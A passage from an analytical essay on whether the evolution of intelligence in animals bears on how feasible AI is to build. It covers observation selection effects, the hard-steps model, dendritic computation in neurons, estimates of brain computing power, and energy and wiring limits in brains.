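Some of the evidence that seems to favour Conway Morris would exist even if Gould were right. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. Bats and dolphins have sonar, so it is probably not absurdly hard to evolve. If it were, we would not expect to find it on Earth. The same reasoning fails for human-level intelligence because nobody would be here to ask the question if such intelligence had not evolved, which is known as an observation selection effect.

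The effect also applies to the steps that led to humans. If human-level intelligence requires complex cells and nervous systems, then the ancestors of any observer must have acquired both, however improbable that was. Success in our line of descent is therefore poor evidence that a step was easy. Octopuses are outside that line, so the effect did not guarantee that they would evolve. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation to show how strong evidence from outside our line can be. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

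Evidence from octopuses and crows avoids only part of the bias, because whatever they share with us may itself have arisen by luck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, besides neurons, the wormlike common ancestor may have had some obscure genetic mechanism that later made complex brains possible, much as *Pax-6* and light-sensitive proteins existed before complex eyes. Shared events pose the same problem. If mammals and birds could evolve large brains only because a meteor had removed the dinosaurs, then elephants and crows owe their abilities to the same accident as humans do, though it is less clear that octopuses do.

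Two other gaps remain. Animal algorithms may not scale up, and no second lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason not to infer too much from the absence of a second lineage. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from doing so, most observers will find that theirs is the only such species, even on planets where the last step to that level is fairly easy.

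### Two ways of reasoning about observers

How much we can infer from our own existence depends on an unresolved question in probability theory. According to the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should each reason as if we were a random sample from all observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, since we exist, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

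Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know these rules, and you learn that your room is among the first ten. Under SSA, heads and tails were equally likely before you learned this. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 1 / (1 + 1/100), or 100/101. Under SIA, you should at first have thought tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number cancels that advantage, so the two outcomes are now equally likely.

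The two assumptions also lead to different conclusions about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under SSA, with intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of humans is not evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from octopuses and the timing of evolution. Under SIA, the existence of humans is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it evolves on most planets with life instead of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies the relative probability of easy evolution by that factor. Even if all other evidence made extreme difficulty a trillion trillion times as likely, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve.

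Under SIA, the evidence suggests that evolving intelligence is of intermediate difficulty, though far easier than if it happened on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find, as we do, that it had taken more than four billion years on their planet. If it were common everywhere, we might also expect to see signs of aliens.

SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. It implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Shulman and Bostrom do not choose between the assumptions. They conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, while the implications of SSA are mixed and perhaps support it moderately. The animal evidence therefore matters most to people who reject SIA.

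### Hard steps and the age of the Earth

The timing of human evolution provides evidence separate from that of other clever animals. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used it to argue that observers are rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) recounts his reasoning. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years, although Carter saw no reason why evolution should work on the same timescale as a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence typically takes far longer, in which case most planets would run out of time. On the few where it did evolve, it would still have to arise before the star died, quite possibly late in the star's life.

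He proposed that human evolution had depended on one or two hard steps. A hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which the planet can support life. Each step can happen only after the one before it, and then has the same small chance of happening every year. On most planets not even the first step happens. On the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, they are spread out like n points placed at random in the habitable period, so they tend to be evenly spaced. If that period lasts T years, the expected time of step m is

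mT / (n + 1).

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) uses this formula to estimate how many hard steps there were. If four had to happen in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years, we would expect them after about 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion left at the end. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and recent estimates give its biosphere roughly another billion years, so four steps fit well. Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun kept burning normally, and on that assumption one or two steps fitted better. The expected times are averages, and the steps on any one planet may be quite unevenly spaced.

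The spacing does not depend on how hard the steps are. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagined people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about those who succeed, a lock that would normally take 100 hours and one that would take a million years will each seem to have taken about 15 minutes. We therefore cannot infer from the timing how unlikely each step was, but we can use it to limit how many there probably were. The chance that the last of n hard steps happens within the first 80% of the habitable period, as it did on Earth, is 0.8ⁿ. That is 41% for four steps, 21% for seven and about 2 in ten billion for a hundred.

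Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the observation selection effect can hide a few hard steps but not hundreds. It is also unlikely to be hiding more than one in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This helps the case for AI, particularly if the hard steps came early. As Shulman notes, engineers who already have computers do not need to evolve multicellular life. But the timing of evolution would not reveal one kind of luck. Perhaps some sort of nervous system always evolves quickly, but rarely one that can be scaled up to human level, and the first sort to evolve keeps out the others. Evolution would then take an ordinary amount of time on planets that happened to start with the right sort.

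### The 2025 reassessment

Carter assumed that nothing much could have delayed the evolution of humans. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues argue that the Earth itself delayed it. They also question whether the usual candidates for hard steps were improbable. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals and *Homo sapiens*. Only one of the eight published lists they compare includes animal intelligence.

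Each of the five popular candidates seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first success may have prevented later ones by filling the available niche or by changing the environment, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life had begun. Or there may have been several successes, and all but one died out. Chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that an ancestor of plants took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, had separately acquired something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no one would know that it had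 happened twice.

On this account, humans arrived late because the atmosphere took a long time to become breathable. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere did not reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, roughly 91% of the way through Earth's history. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted that model.

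When an environmental barrier such as low oxygen disappears, several lineages that were ready to cross it may each do so. Complex cognition in mammals, birds and cephalopods seems to fit this pattern better than it fits a single improbable event. But oxygen does not explain why only one lineage built a technological civilisation. Watson sees no fundamental reason why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, so he still counts humans as an improbable step. Mills and colleagues reply that human abilities differ from those of other animals mostly in degree, and that humans may have eliminated their closest rivals.

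The two models can be combined. If D is the total time during which the environment ruled out the next step, Watson's formula for the expected time of the last step becomes (nT + D) / (n + 1). With a delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit for the Earth falls from four hard steps to two or three. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson also allows that there may have been fewer hard steps if delays took up part of the time. Astronomers may eventually be able to test the remaining disagreement. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, they will almost certainly not find it on other planets. Finding a planet with both oxygen and methane in its atmosphere would be strong evidence that photosynthesis of this kind was not a hard step.

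### Likely to evolve and possible to build

Even if we knew whether complex cognition was bound to evolve, we could not infer from that how hard it is to build AI. Shulman cites fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Evolution works mostly through small changes that are each useful at the time, whereas engineers can use theory and plan several steps ahead. If Gould was right that human intelligence was a freak accident, we would lose only one reason for thinking that intelligent systems are easy to find, and people could still study the human brain as a working physical example.

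A trait can also be easy to evolve, but only under conditions that engineers cannot reproduce. Once there were neurons, oxygen-rich seas and predators, octopus-level cognition may have been quite likely to evolve, just as citrate use became more likely after the right earlier mutation, but engineers start from different conditions. Evolution also took place in a physical world that did not have to be simulated, and about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any one time. Shulman and Bostrom note that robots learning in the physical world at normal speed might need millions of years to repeat important evolutionary developments. They doubt that engineers need to copy nature so closely, and think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better. That is an engineering question, and counting the animals that evolved complex cognition cannot settle it.

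### The paths open to brains and to computers

Solé and Seoane (2022), in *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, ask whether engineers could build kinds of mind that evolution never produced. At one extreme, which resembles Gould's view, many very different minds are possible and evolution has found only a few. At the other, which resembles Conway Morris's, a small number of design principles limits what any mind can be like. They lean towards the second view, partly because birds, mammals and octopuses perform similar cognitive tasks with very different brains.

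They also point to similarities between brains and artificial networks, but not all of these are independent evidence. Researchers modelled the first artificial units on neurons, so the resemblance between the two is partly due to copying. Other similarities emerged in training. Image-recognition networks often develop edge detectors in their early layers, and the retina has them too. Solé and Seoane suggest that this happens because edges are the simplest and most salient features of natural images. An inference from animals to networks can rely on a common cause of this kind, but only for the traits that the cause explains. The prominence of edges in natural images is a reason to expect edge detectors in a network trained on photographs, but not to expect unrelated animal traits such as hunger.

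Solé and Seoane compare natural and artificial minds by placing them in a space with three dimensions: how complex their computation is, how autonomous they are and how much they interact with others. Organisms cluster at high autonomy. Artificial systems have much less autonomy, and the gap widens as systems become more complex or more social. Solé and Seoane attribute the gap to natural selection, which favours organisms that can maintain themselves. They positioned the systems by judgement rather than measurement, and they placed AI in May 2022, before the current generation of language models. A region of the space may be empty because no such mind is possible or because nobody has built one yet. Nervous systems have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while artificial networks are only a few decades old.

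Solé and Seoane also draw on the biologist Pere Alberch, who found that deformed embryos fall into regular types even though natural selection never favoured them. They infer that the range of possible minds may be similarly limited. But the regularities Alberch described come from the way embryos develop, so a limit with that source would apply to animals and not to networks. A limit that came from the structure of images would apply to both.

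Finally, they conclude that if only a few designs for autonomous minds are possible, AI will need bodies and evolution to reach them. This does not follow, because there can be more than one way to reach a design, even if it is the only good one. Image-recognition networks, for example, developed edge detectors through training, without bodies or natural selection.

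## Biological neurons and artificial units

Artificial units began as very simple models of neurons. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires if the total crosses a threshold, and showed that networks of such devices could perform logical operations. In *Cellular computation and cognition*, Fitch (2023) writes that the units have changed little since then. He considers this a serious omission because each biological neuron is "a complex computer in its own right", about as powerful as an entire artificial network of the 1990s. All the animals usually cited for complex cognition inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and no language model has them. Whether this difference matters depends on what the added complexity of biological neurons contributes to cognition.

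### From synapse to spike

Pyramidal neurons are the main excitatory cells of the mammalian cortex. Each has a tree of branches, the dendrites, that receives signals, and a long fibre, the axon, that sends them. A signal arrives at a synapse, where a chemical from the sending cell opens ion channels, briefly changing the voltage there. The change spreads along the dendrite towards the cell body, becoming weaker and slower on the way. A neuron typically has thousands or tens of thousands of synapses, so one synapse rarely makes much difference.

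*A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* (Stingl, Draguhn and Both, 2024) describes several processes in dendrites that let a neuron do more than add up its inputs. Many of them involve the NMDA receptor, a type of channel that opens only if the chemical glutamate is present and the local voltage has already risen. Two inputs that arrive together on the same branch can therefore produce a much larger response than the sum of their separate effects, while the same inputs on different branches may just add up. If the response is strong enough, the branch produces an NMDA spike, a large pulse of voltage that can stay within that branch. Some branches also respond especially strongly when neighbouring synapses become active in order from the tip towards the cell body.

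The combined effect of all the branches reaches the start of the axon. If the voltage there crosses a threshold, the cell fires an action potential, or spike, which is about the same size every time and travels along the axon to other cells. The spike also travels back into the dendrites. If it coincides with an input to the far branches, it can trigger a long calcium spike and then a burst of further spikes. In the large pyramidal cells of layer 5 of the cortex, the far branches receive signals from other cortical areas and the nearer ones from the senses, so this mechanism may help to combine these signals.

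An artificial unit only applies a function f to the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, y = f(w·x + b). It has no branches, so it makes no difference which inputs are neighbours. It also has no internal clock or memory, so the order in which inputs arrive makes no difference unless another part of the network tracks it.

### What a branch adds

The standard example of a task that one artificial unit cannot perform is exclusive or (XOR). The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 if both or neither are. The unit's total is s(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, so the sums s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) and s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) both equal w₁ + w₂ + 2b. For an ordinary f, which never gives a lower output for a higher total, XOR would require s(1, 0) and s(0, 1) both to be higher than s(0, 0) and s(1, 1). The first sum would then be larger than the second, but they are equal, so no choice of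 weights works.

A common simplified model of a neuron with dendrites has two layers. Each branch adds up its own inputs and applies a nonlinear function g, and the cell body then adds up the branches and applies a second function:

y = f(c₁ · g(w₁·x) + c₂ · g(w₂·x) + … + b)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the lists of weights on the first and second branches, and c₁ and c₂ measure how strongly those branches affect the cell body. Two branches are enough to compute XOR if the first input excites branch 1 and inhibits branch 2 with equal strength, and the second input does the reverse. A branch becomes active if its total weighted input is at least 1, and the cell fires if at least one branch is active.

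| Inputs | Total on branch 1 | Total on branch 2 | Active branches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | −1 | branch 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 1 | branch 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The inhibition is essential because XOR is not a positive function. Cazé and Stimberg (2021), in *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations*, define a positive function as one whose output never falls when another input switches on. Excitatory synapses on branches whose response increases with input can produce only positive functions. A cortical cell normally either excites or inhibits its targets, so in a real brain the negative effects in the table would have to come through additional, inhibitory cells.

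Some human neurons may be able to compute XOR on their own, responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2020 study by Albert Gidon and colleagues, who recorded simultaneously from the cell body and the main upper dendrite of human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. Gidon's team found a new kind of calcium spike that was largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger. A branch with this property can compute XOR because two inputs together can produce a weaker spike than either one alone. The team demonstrated XOR in a computer model of the cell, so the recordings are direct evidence only for the unusual spikes. Shapira and colleagues write that rat neurons in the same layers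 lack the current that produces these spikes.

Although a single neuron can compute XOR and a single ordinary unit cannot, artificial networks can compute it too. Three ordinary units are enough, with two acting as the branches and one as the cell body. A single unit can also compute XOR if its function f rises and then falls.

### A network that imitates one neuron

It is harder to say how many artificial units it takes to do everything that one neuron does. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2020 preprint of a paper published in *Neuron* in 2021, Beniaguev, Segev and London fed random patterns of excitatory and inhibitory input to a detailed simulation of a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained artificial networks to predict both from the input, millisecond by millisecond.

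The team first checked the method on a textbook model neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit reproduced it almost perfectly. Fully connected networks, including deep and wide ones, failed to imitate the detailed cell in every configuration the team tried. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the recent history of the input, with seven layers of 128 channels each. On new input, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage, and its spike predictions scored 0.991 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A summary by the Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Brain Sciences, ELSC's *Paper of the month* (2021), gives the required depth in the 2021 version as five to eight layers.

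Most of this depth was due to the NMDA receptors. When the team removed them from the simulated cell and trained new networks, a single hidden layer of 128 units fit equally well. A single hidden unit was not enough, so the cell's other mechanisms also add some complexity. In a separate test on one branch with nine NMDA synapses, a network with four hidden units reproduced the branch's response.

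Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning in a neuron changes only its synapses, which correspond to the input layer of their seven-layer network. The other layers represent the physics of the cell, which on this account stays fixed, so the result does not show that each neuron can learn as much as a seven-layer network. Beniaguev and colleagues also describe their measure as an upper bound, because a much smaller network might exist that their training failed to find.

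### A much smaller imitation

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, that predicted spikes to the same standard as the convolutional network with about 53,000 adjustable numbers instead of about 10 million. The convolutional network keeps no running record of the cell's state, so it computes each prediction from a window of past input. The ELM neuron stores the state in a small set of memory values that fade at different rates, and a small network with one hidden layer updates them as new input arrives.

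A second version starts by adding up neighbouring inputs, much as a short stretch of dendrite does, and needed only 8,104 adjustable numbers. An ordinary artificial unit with the simulated cell's 1,278 inputs would have 1,279. By this measure, the neuron is about six times as complex as the unit, compared with thousands of times when measured with the convolutional network. However, the second version had the advantage of using information about which synapses were neighbours, and it performed worse when that information was wrong.

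The ELM results show that the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the network's design. They do not show that a neuron is just an artificial unit, because the fit became significantly worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, and a good fit required between 10 and 20 memory values. Both studies also imitated a simulated neuron, so neither could detect anything that the simulation leaves out, such as the memories that Fitch thinks neurons store inside the cell in addition to those in their synapses.

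### Human and rat neurons

The same method can rank neurons from different species. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint from December 2024, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues trained networks of fixed size to imitate models of human and rat cells, and rated a cell as more complex the worse the imitation was. They used 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*. The human cells were harder to imitate. Shapira and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, attribute this to larger, more elaborate dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

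Other measurements show the same pattern. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* cites an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, compared with 5.5 millimetres in rodents. In one modelling study, a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, while a rat cell could produce 14.

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The title of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, makes a much larger claim, which a comparison of two species cannot support. Humans and rats also differ in how many neurons they have and how those neurons connect, so more complex cells may contribute a lot or very little to the difference in intelligence. Shapira and colleagues note that other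 mammals also have cortical neurons with large dendritic trees. The comparison included no crows or octopuses, so it cannot show whether complex pyramidal cells go with complex cognition across the animals that matter for the argument from convergence.

### Whether cognition uses the complexity

A system can be hard to imitate without doing anything useful with its complexity. Predicting every ripple on a pond would take a large network, but nobody thinks the pond is solving a problem. The simulated neuron received random input, so the networks had to learn its responses to many patterns that a living neuron may never receive. ELSC's *In the Spotlight* puts one cortical neuron as equivalent to about 600 to 900 artificial units, but says that future work will have to determine which of the neuron's capabilities the brain actually uses.

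Some of the complexity probably has other functions. Dendrites provide surface area for many synapses in a small space (*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*). But long dendrites distort the signals that travel along them, and Stingl and colleagues describe channels that partly correct the distortion. An imitation of the neuron has to reproduce both the distortion and the correction, but an artificial unit needs neither because it has no dendrites to distort its inputs.

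There is evidence that a neuron's shape affects what working circuits do. In many pyramidal cells of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, the axon grows out of a dendrite instead of the cell body. Signals on that dendrite can bypass the inhibition around the cell body that blocks signals from other dendrites. Stingl and colleagues report that when this inhibition is strong, the cells that remain active are mostly those with such axons. The position of a synapse can therefore determine which cells fire. This doesn't show that cognition requires dendrites, because an artificial network could give some inputs the same advantage through its weights and connections.

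### What simple units cost

In principle, simple units can always replace a rich neuron, because a large enough network of them can approximate any function. Beniaguev and colleagues did this in practice when they reproduced their simulated neuron with artificial units. Their result makes neurons look powerful, but it is also evidence that simple units can reproduce what a neuron computes. The replacement may still need many units, lose precision or be hard to train.

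Cazé and Stimberg give an example in which a simple threshold unit needs more precise weights than a neuron with two branches. Suppose a neuron should fire only if one dominant input is active together with at least one of n − 1 others. A simple threshold unit can do this only with very unequal weights. If the smallest weight is 1, the other inputs together contribute at least n − 1 when all are active, so with whole-number weights the threshold must be at least n. The dominant input and any single other must reach that threshold, so the dominant weight must be at least n − 1. With 101 inputs, one weight has to be at least 100 times as large as another. A neuron with two branches can give every synapse the same strength. The dominant input has its own branch and the others share a branch whose response saturates at 1, so the cell fires only when the total reaches 2.

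Chavlis and Poirazi tested whether artificial networks benefit from a dendrite-like structure in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They grouped units into dendrites, each connected to one cell body, and gave each dendrite input from only part of an image. On six image-classification datasets, the dendritic networks matched the best accuracy of fully connected networks while using between a tenth and a thousandth as many trainable parameters. Their own best accuracy was only slightly higher. They were also less prone to overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

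Part of the saving came from limiting each dendrite to part of the image. When every dendrite received the whole image, the advantage in size disappeared. Networks with random sparse connections came closer to the dendritic networks' efficiency when they sampled the image in the same way, but they did not match it. Each artificial dendrite in this study was an ordinary unit that summed its weighted inputs and applied a nonlinear function. The experiment therefore supports a particular way of connecting simple units, but it does not show that networks need more complex units. It also used small networks that classified images, so it is weak evidence about language models.

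*Avoiding Catastrophe* raises a stronger objection, that adding more simple units does not help in some settings. A network with dendrite-like components learned several tasks by reinforcement learning and did far better than a standard three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. The paper attributes the standard network's failure to interference, in which learning one task disrupts what the network needs for another, and concludes that extra hidden units cannot solve this. But a comparison with a few three-layer networks does not rule out other architectures or training methods. The successful network was also artificial and ran on an ordinary computer, so even if the paper is right about which designs learn best, its result is not an objection to the feasibility of AI.

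### Which abilities simple units are enough for

Every intelligent animal has complex neurons, so only artificial networks can show whether simple units are sufficient for an ability, and each ability has to be tested separately.

Networks of artificial units can recognise objects in photographs, and the language models of 2026 can hold long conversations, write and correct working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems, so none of these abilities requires dendrites. But the transformers used in language models are not made only of units of the form f(w·x + b). They also use attention, which multiplies numbers computed from one part of a text by numbers computed from another, whereas a single artificial unit never multiplies two of its inputs together. The success of language models therefore shows what simple units can do in combination with attention.

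Abilities at which brains still do better provide weaker evidence about whether rich neurons matter. Chavlis and Poirazi wrote in 2024 that AI systems often fail at learning continually and at transferring what they have learned to new tasks. These failures could come from the simpler units, but brains and networks also differ in their learning rules, training and experience. A network's success is more informative, because it shows that the ability does not require rich neurons, even if they contribute to it in animals.

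The complexity of neurons is thus a poor argument against the feasibility of AI, or against the claim that many architectures can support complex cognition. It is a better argument against treating one neuron as equivalent to one artificial unit, such as when ranking a language model against a crow by counting the components of each.

### How many operations the brain performs

Estimates of the brain's computing power usually multiply the number of neurons by the number of operations needed to imitate each one. The second number depends on the neuron model. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, according to Shapira and colleagues. Suppose each has 1,278 inputs, like the simulated rat cell, and each adjustable number in a model requires one multiplication every time the model runs.

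| Model of each neuron | Multiplications per neuron per second | For the whole cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial unit, with one multiplication per incoming spike and one spike per second on each input | About 1,300 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Artificial unit, run every millisecond | 1.3 million | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| ELM neuron with grouped inputs, run every millisecond | 8.1 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Standard ELM neuron, run every millisecond | 53 million | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ |
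| Convolutional network, run every millisecond | 10 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |

The estimates differ by a factor of about eight million. They are rough because they cover only the cortex and treat every neuron there as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, among the largest and most complex types. A full simulation of the cell's electrical activity would take more computation, since Beniaguev and colleagues found that their convolutional network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation it imitated.

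The last three rows describe models that predict the same cell's spikes about equally well. The largest needs more than a thousand times as many multiplications as the smallest, a difference that reflects the models' efficiency rather than the brain. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, inferred from the convolutional network that people had probably been underestimating the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. They may have been, but the smaller models suggest a much smaller correction. Replacing artificial units with the more compact ELM neuron, with both run every millisecond, raises the estimate only about sixfold.

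The choice can shift forecasts of AI by decades. If the computing power available for a given price doubled every two years, getting from the lowest estimate in the table to the highest would take about 46 years. Shulman and Bostrom's range for replaying evolution on a computer is wide largely because they allowed for neuron models with very different amounts of detail.

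## Energy, wiring and size limits

An animal has to eat enough to run its brain, fit the brain inside its body and, if it flies, carry it through the air. All the animals usually cited for complex cognition face some of these limits, so their brains may resemble one another because of the shared limits rather than because intelligence requires it. Artificial networks run in buildings connected to a power grid. If a feature of brains mainly saves energy or space, an intelligent network may do without it, unless the network is also short of energy or space.

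### What a spike costs

According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, or close to 50% in infants. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts. Its cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work. After each spike, a neuron uses ATP to pump charged particles back across its membrane.

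By a rough calculation, the energy supply of the human cortex allows each neuron about 11 spikes a minute, or one every five or six seconds. A cortical neuron uses about 2.2 billion molecules of ATP to pump ions back across its membrane after one spike. After meeting its other energy needs, the cortex has about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute left for this, shared among 16 billion neurons. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives a higher average for the whole human brain, 0.7 spikes a second. Neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but even at this higher average, a neuron with 6,000 synapses receives about 4,200 inputs a second and fires only once every 1.4 seconds.

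Most neurons are therefore silent at any moment, a pattern called sparse firing. If an active neuron fires 20 times a second, an average of 0.7 spikes per second allows only 3.5% of neurons to be active at once. A brain could keep the same average if many neurons fired slowly, but *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* argues that this would be an inefficient way to send information, because each participating neuron has to convey enough to justify the energy its signals use.

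Sparse firing saves energy, so we would expect it in any animal with a tight energy budget, regardless of intelligence. It may also have other uses. Many units in artificial networks also output zero, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that this sparsity helps the networks train well. So a trait that saves energy in brains can appear in artificial networks for a different reason.

### Computation and communication

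Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. These add up to much less than the 20 watts of energy in the glucose the brain receives, because they cover only the cortex and count only the energy in ATP.

Levy and Calvert count only how a neuron combines its inputs as computation, and treat spikes and the release of transmitter at synapses as communication. Counting spikes as computation would change the ratio of communication energy to computation energy. Their estimate also differs from the one in an earlier preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), which put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at over 20 times as much. In both versions, though, sending signals uses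 far more energy than combining them.

### Short wires and local clusters

Long axons take up space and time as well as energy. Signals between the two halves of the human brain take from a few milliseconds to more than 15, depending on the fibre, according to Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*. They also cite a study of how white matter, which contains the long fibres, grows with grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Across 59 mammal species,

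white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^1.23.

A brain with ten times as much grey matter as another has about 17 times as much white matter. White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insectivores, but nearly 80% in whales and elephants.

If every neuron stayed connected to a fixed fraction of the others, the number of connections would grow with the square of the number of neurons. Primates avoid much of this growth. Werbos and Wack report that white matter grows with the number of neurons to the power 1.08 in primates and 2.01 in rodents. Ten times as many neurons would therefore need about 12 times as much white matter in a primate and about 100 times as much in a rodent. Werbos and Wack attribute the difference to the folding of the cortex, which shortens distances, and to a smaller share of neurons with long-range connections. The measurements come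 from other researchers and do not depend on the paper's speculative theory that mammal brains fall into four levels.

Brains that limit their wiring in this way have densely connected local clusters and relatively few long links. *Connectomes* describes a similar pattern in a map of the fibre tracts between regions of the pigeon forebrain, with modules and highly connected hubs like those of mammals. The pigeon is the only bird for which researchers have such a map. Birds and mammals may have inherited part of this pattern from a common ancestor, or it may help any brain to think. The need to limit wiring would also explain it, and comparing animals cannot easily separate these explanations, because all animals have that need.

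In *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size*, Karbowski concludes that limiting a brain's size and biochemical demands probably reduces its computing power. If so, a brain's layout is a compromise, and a system whose connections need less space and energy might do better with a different layout.

### Skulls, births and flight

A mammal's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis at birth, and the skull limits how much the brain can grow afterwards. Birds and octopuses hatch from eggs, and octopuses have no bony skull. Flying birds face a particularly strict size limit because they have to lift their own weight. Limits on size therefore vary more across the clever animals than limits on energy do.

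Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, examined the brains of 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Corvids and parrots also had an unusually large proportion of their neurons in the pallium of the forebrain. A macaw has more forebrain neurons than a macaque, though its brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and the macaque's is about the size of a lemon (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term 'bird brain'*, 2016).

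A crow's small brain is poor evidence that intelligence needs little hardware. Olkowicz and colleagues think that birds' many densely packed forebrain neurons contribute substantially to their intelligence. Anyone who infers from crows that a small artificial network should be enough has to explain why brain mass is a better measure than neuron count.

*Bird brains* suggests that the demands of flight led to small, densely packed neurons, and that the short distances between them may also speed up processing. Flight does not explain everything about clever birds, since corvids and parrots have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than other birds, most of which also fly.

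Bird brains have so many neurons that they would need a great deal of energy if each neuron used as much as a mammal's. Von Eugen and colleagues (2022), in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, gave four awake and six anaesthetised pigeons a radioactive form of glucose and tracked it through their brains with a scanner. In the awake pigeons, each neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron.

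According to Scientific American, researchers measured how much glucose each gram of pigeon brain tissue used, then calculated the amount per neuron from the neuron densities in the 2016 study. If those densities were overestimated, the energy per neuron would be underestimated, so the two findings are not fully independent. Pigeons are also neither corvids nor parrots, so showing that crow neurons use equally little energy would require measurements in crows.

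### Adding a wiring cost to a network

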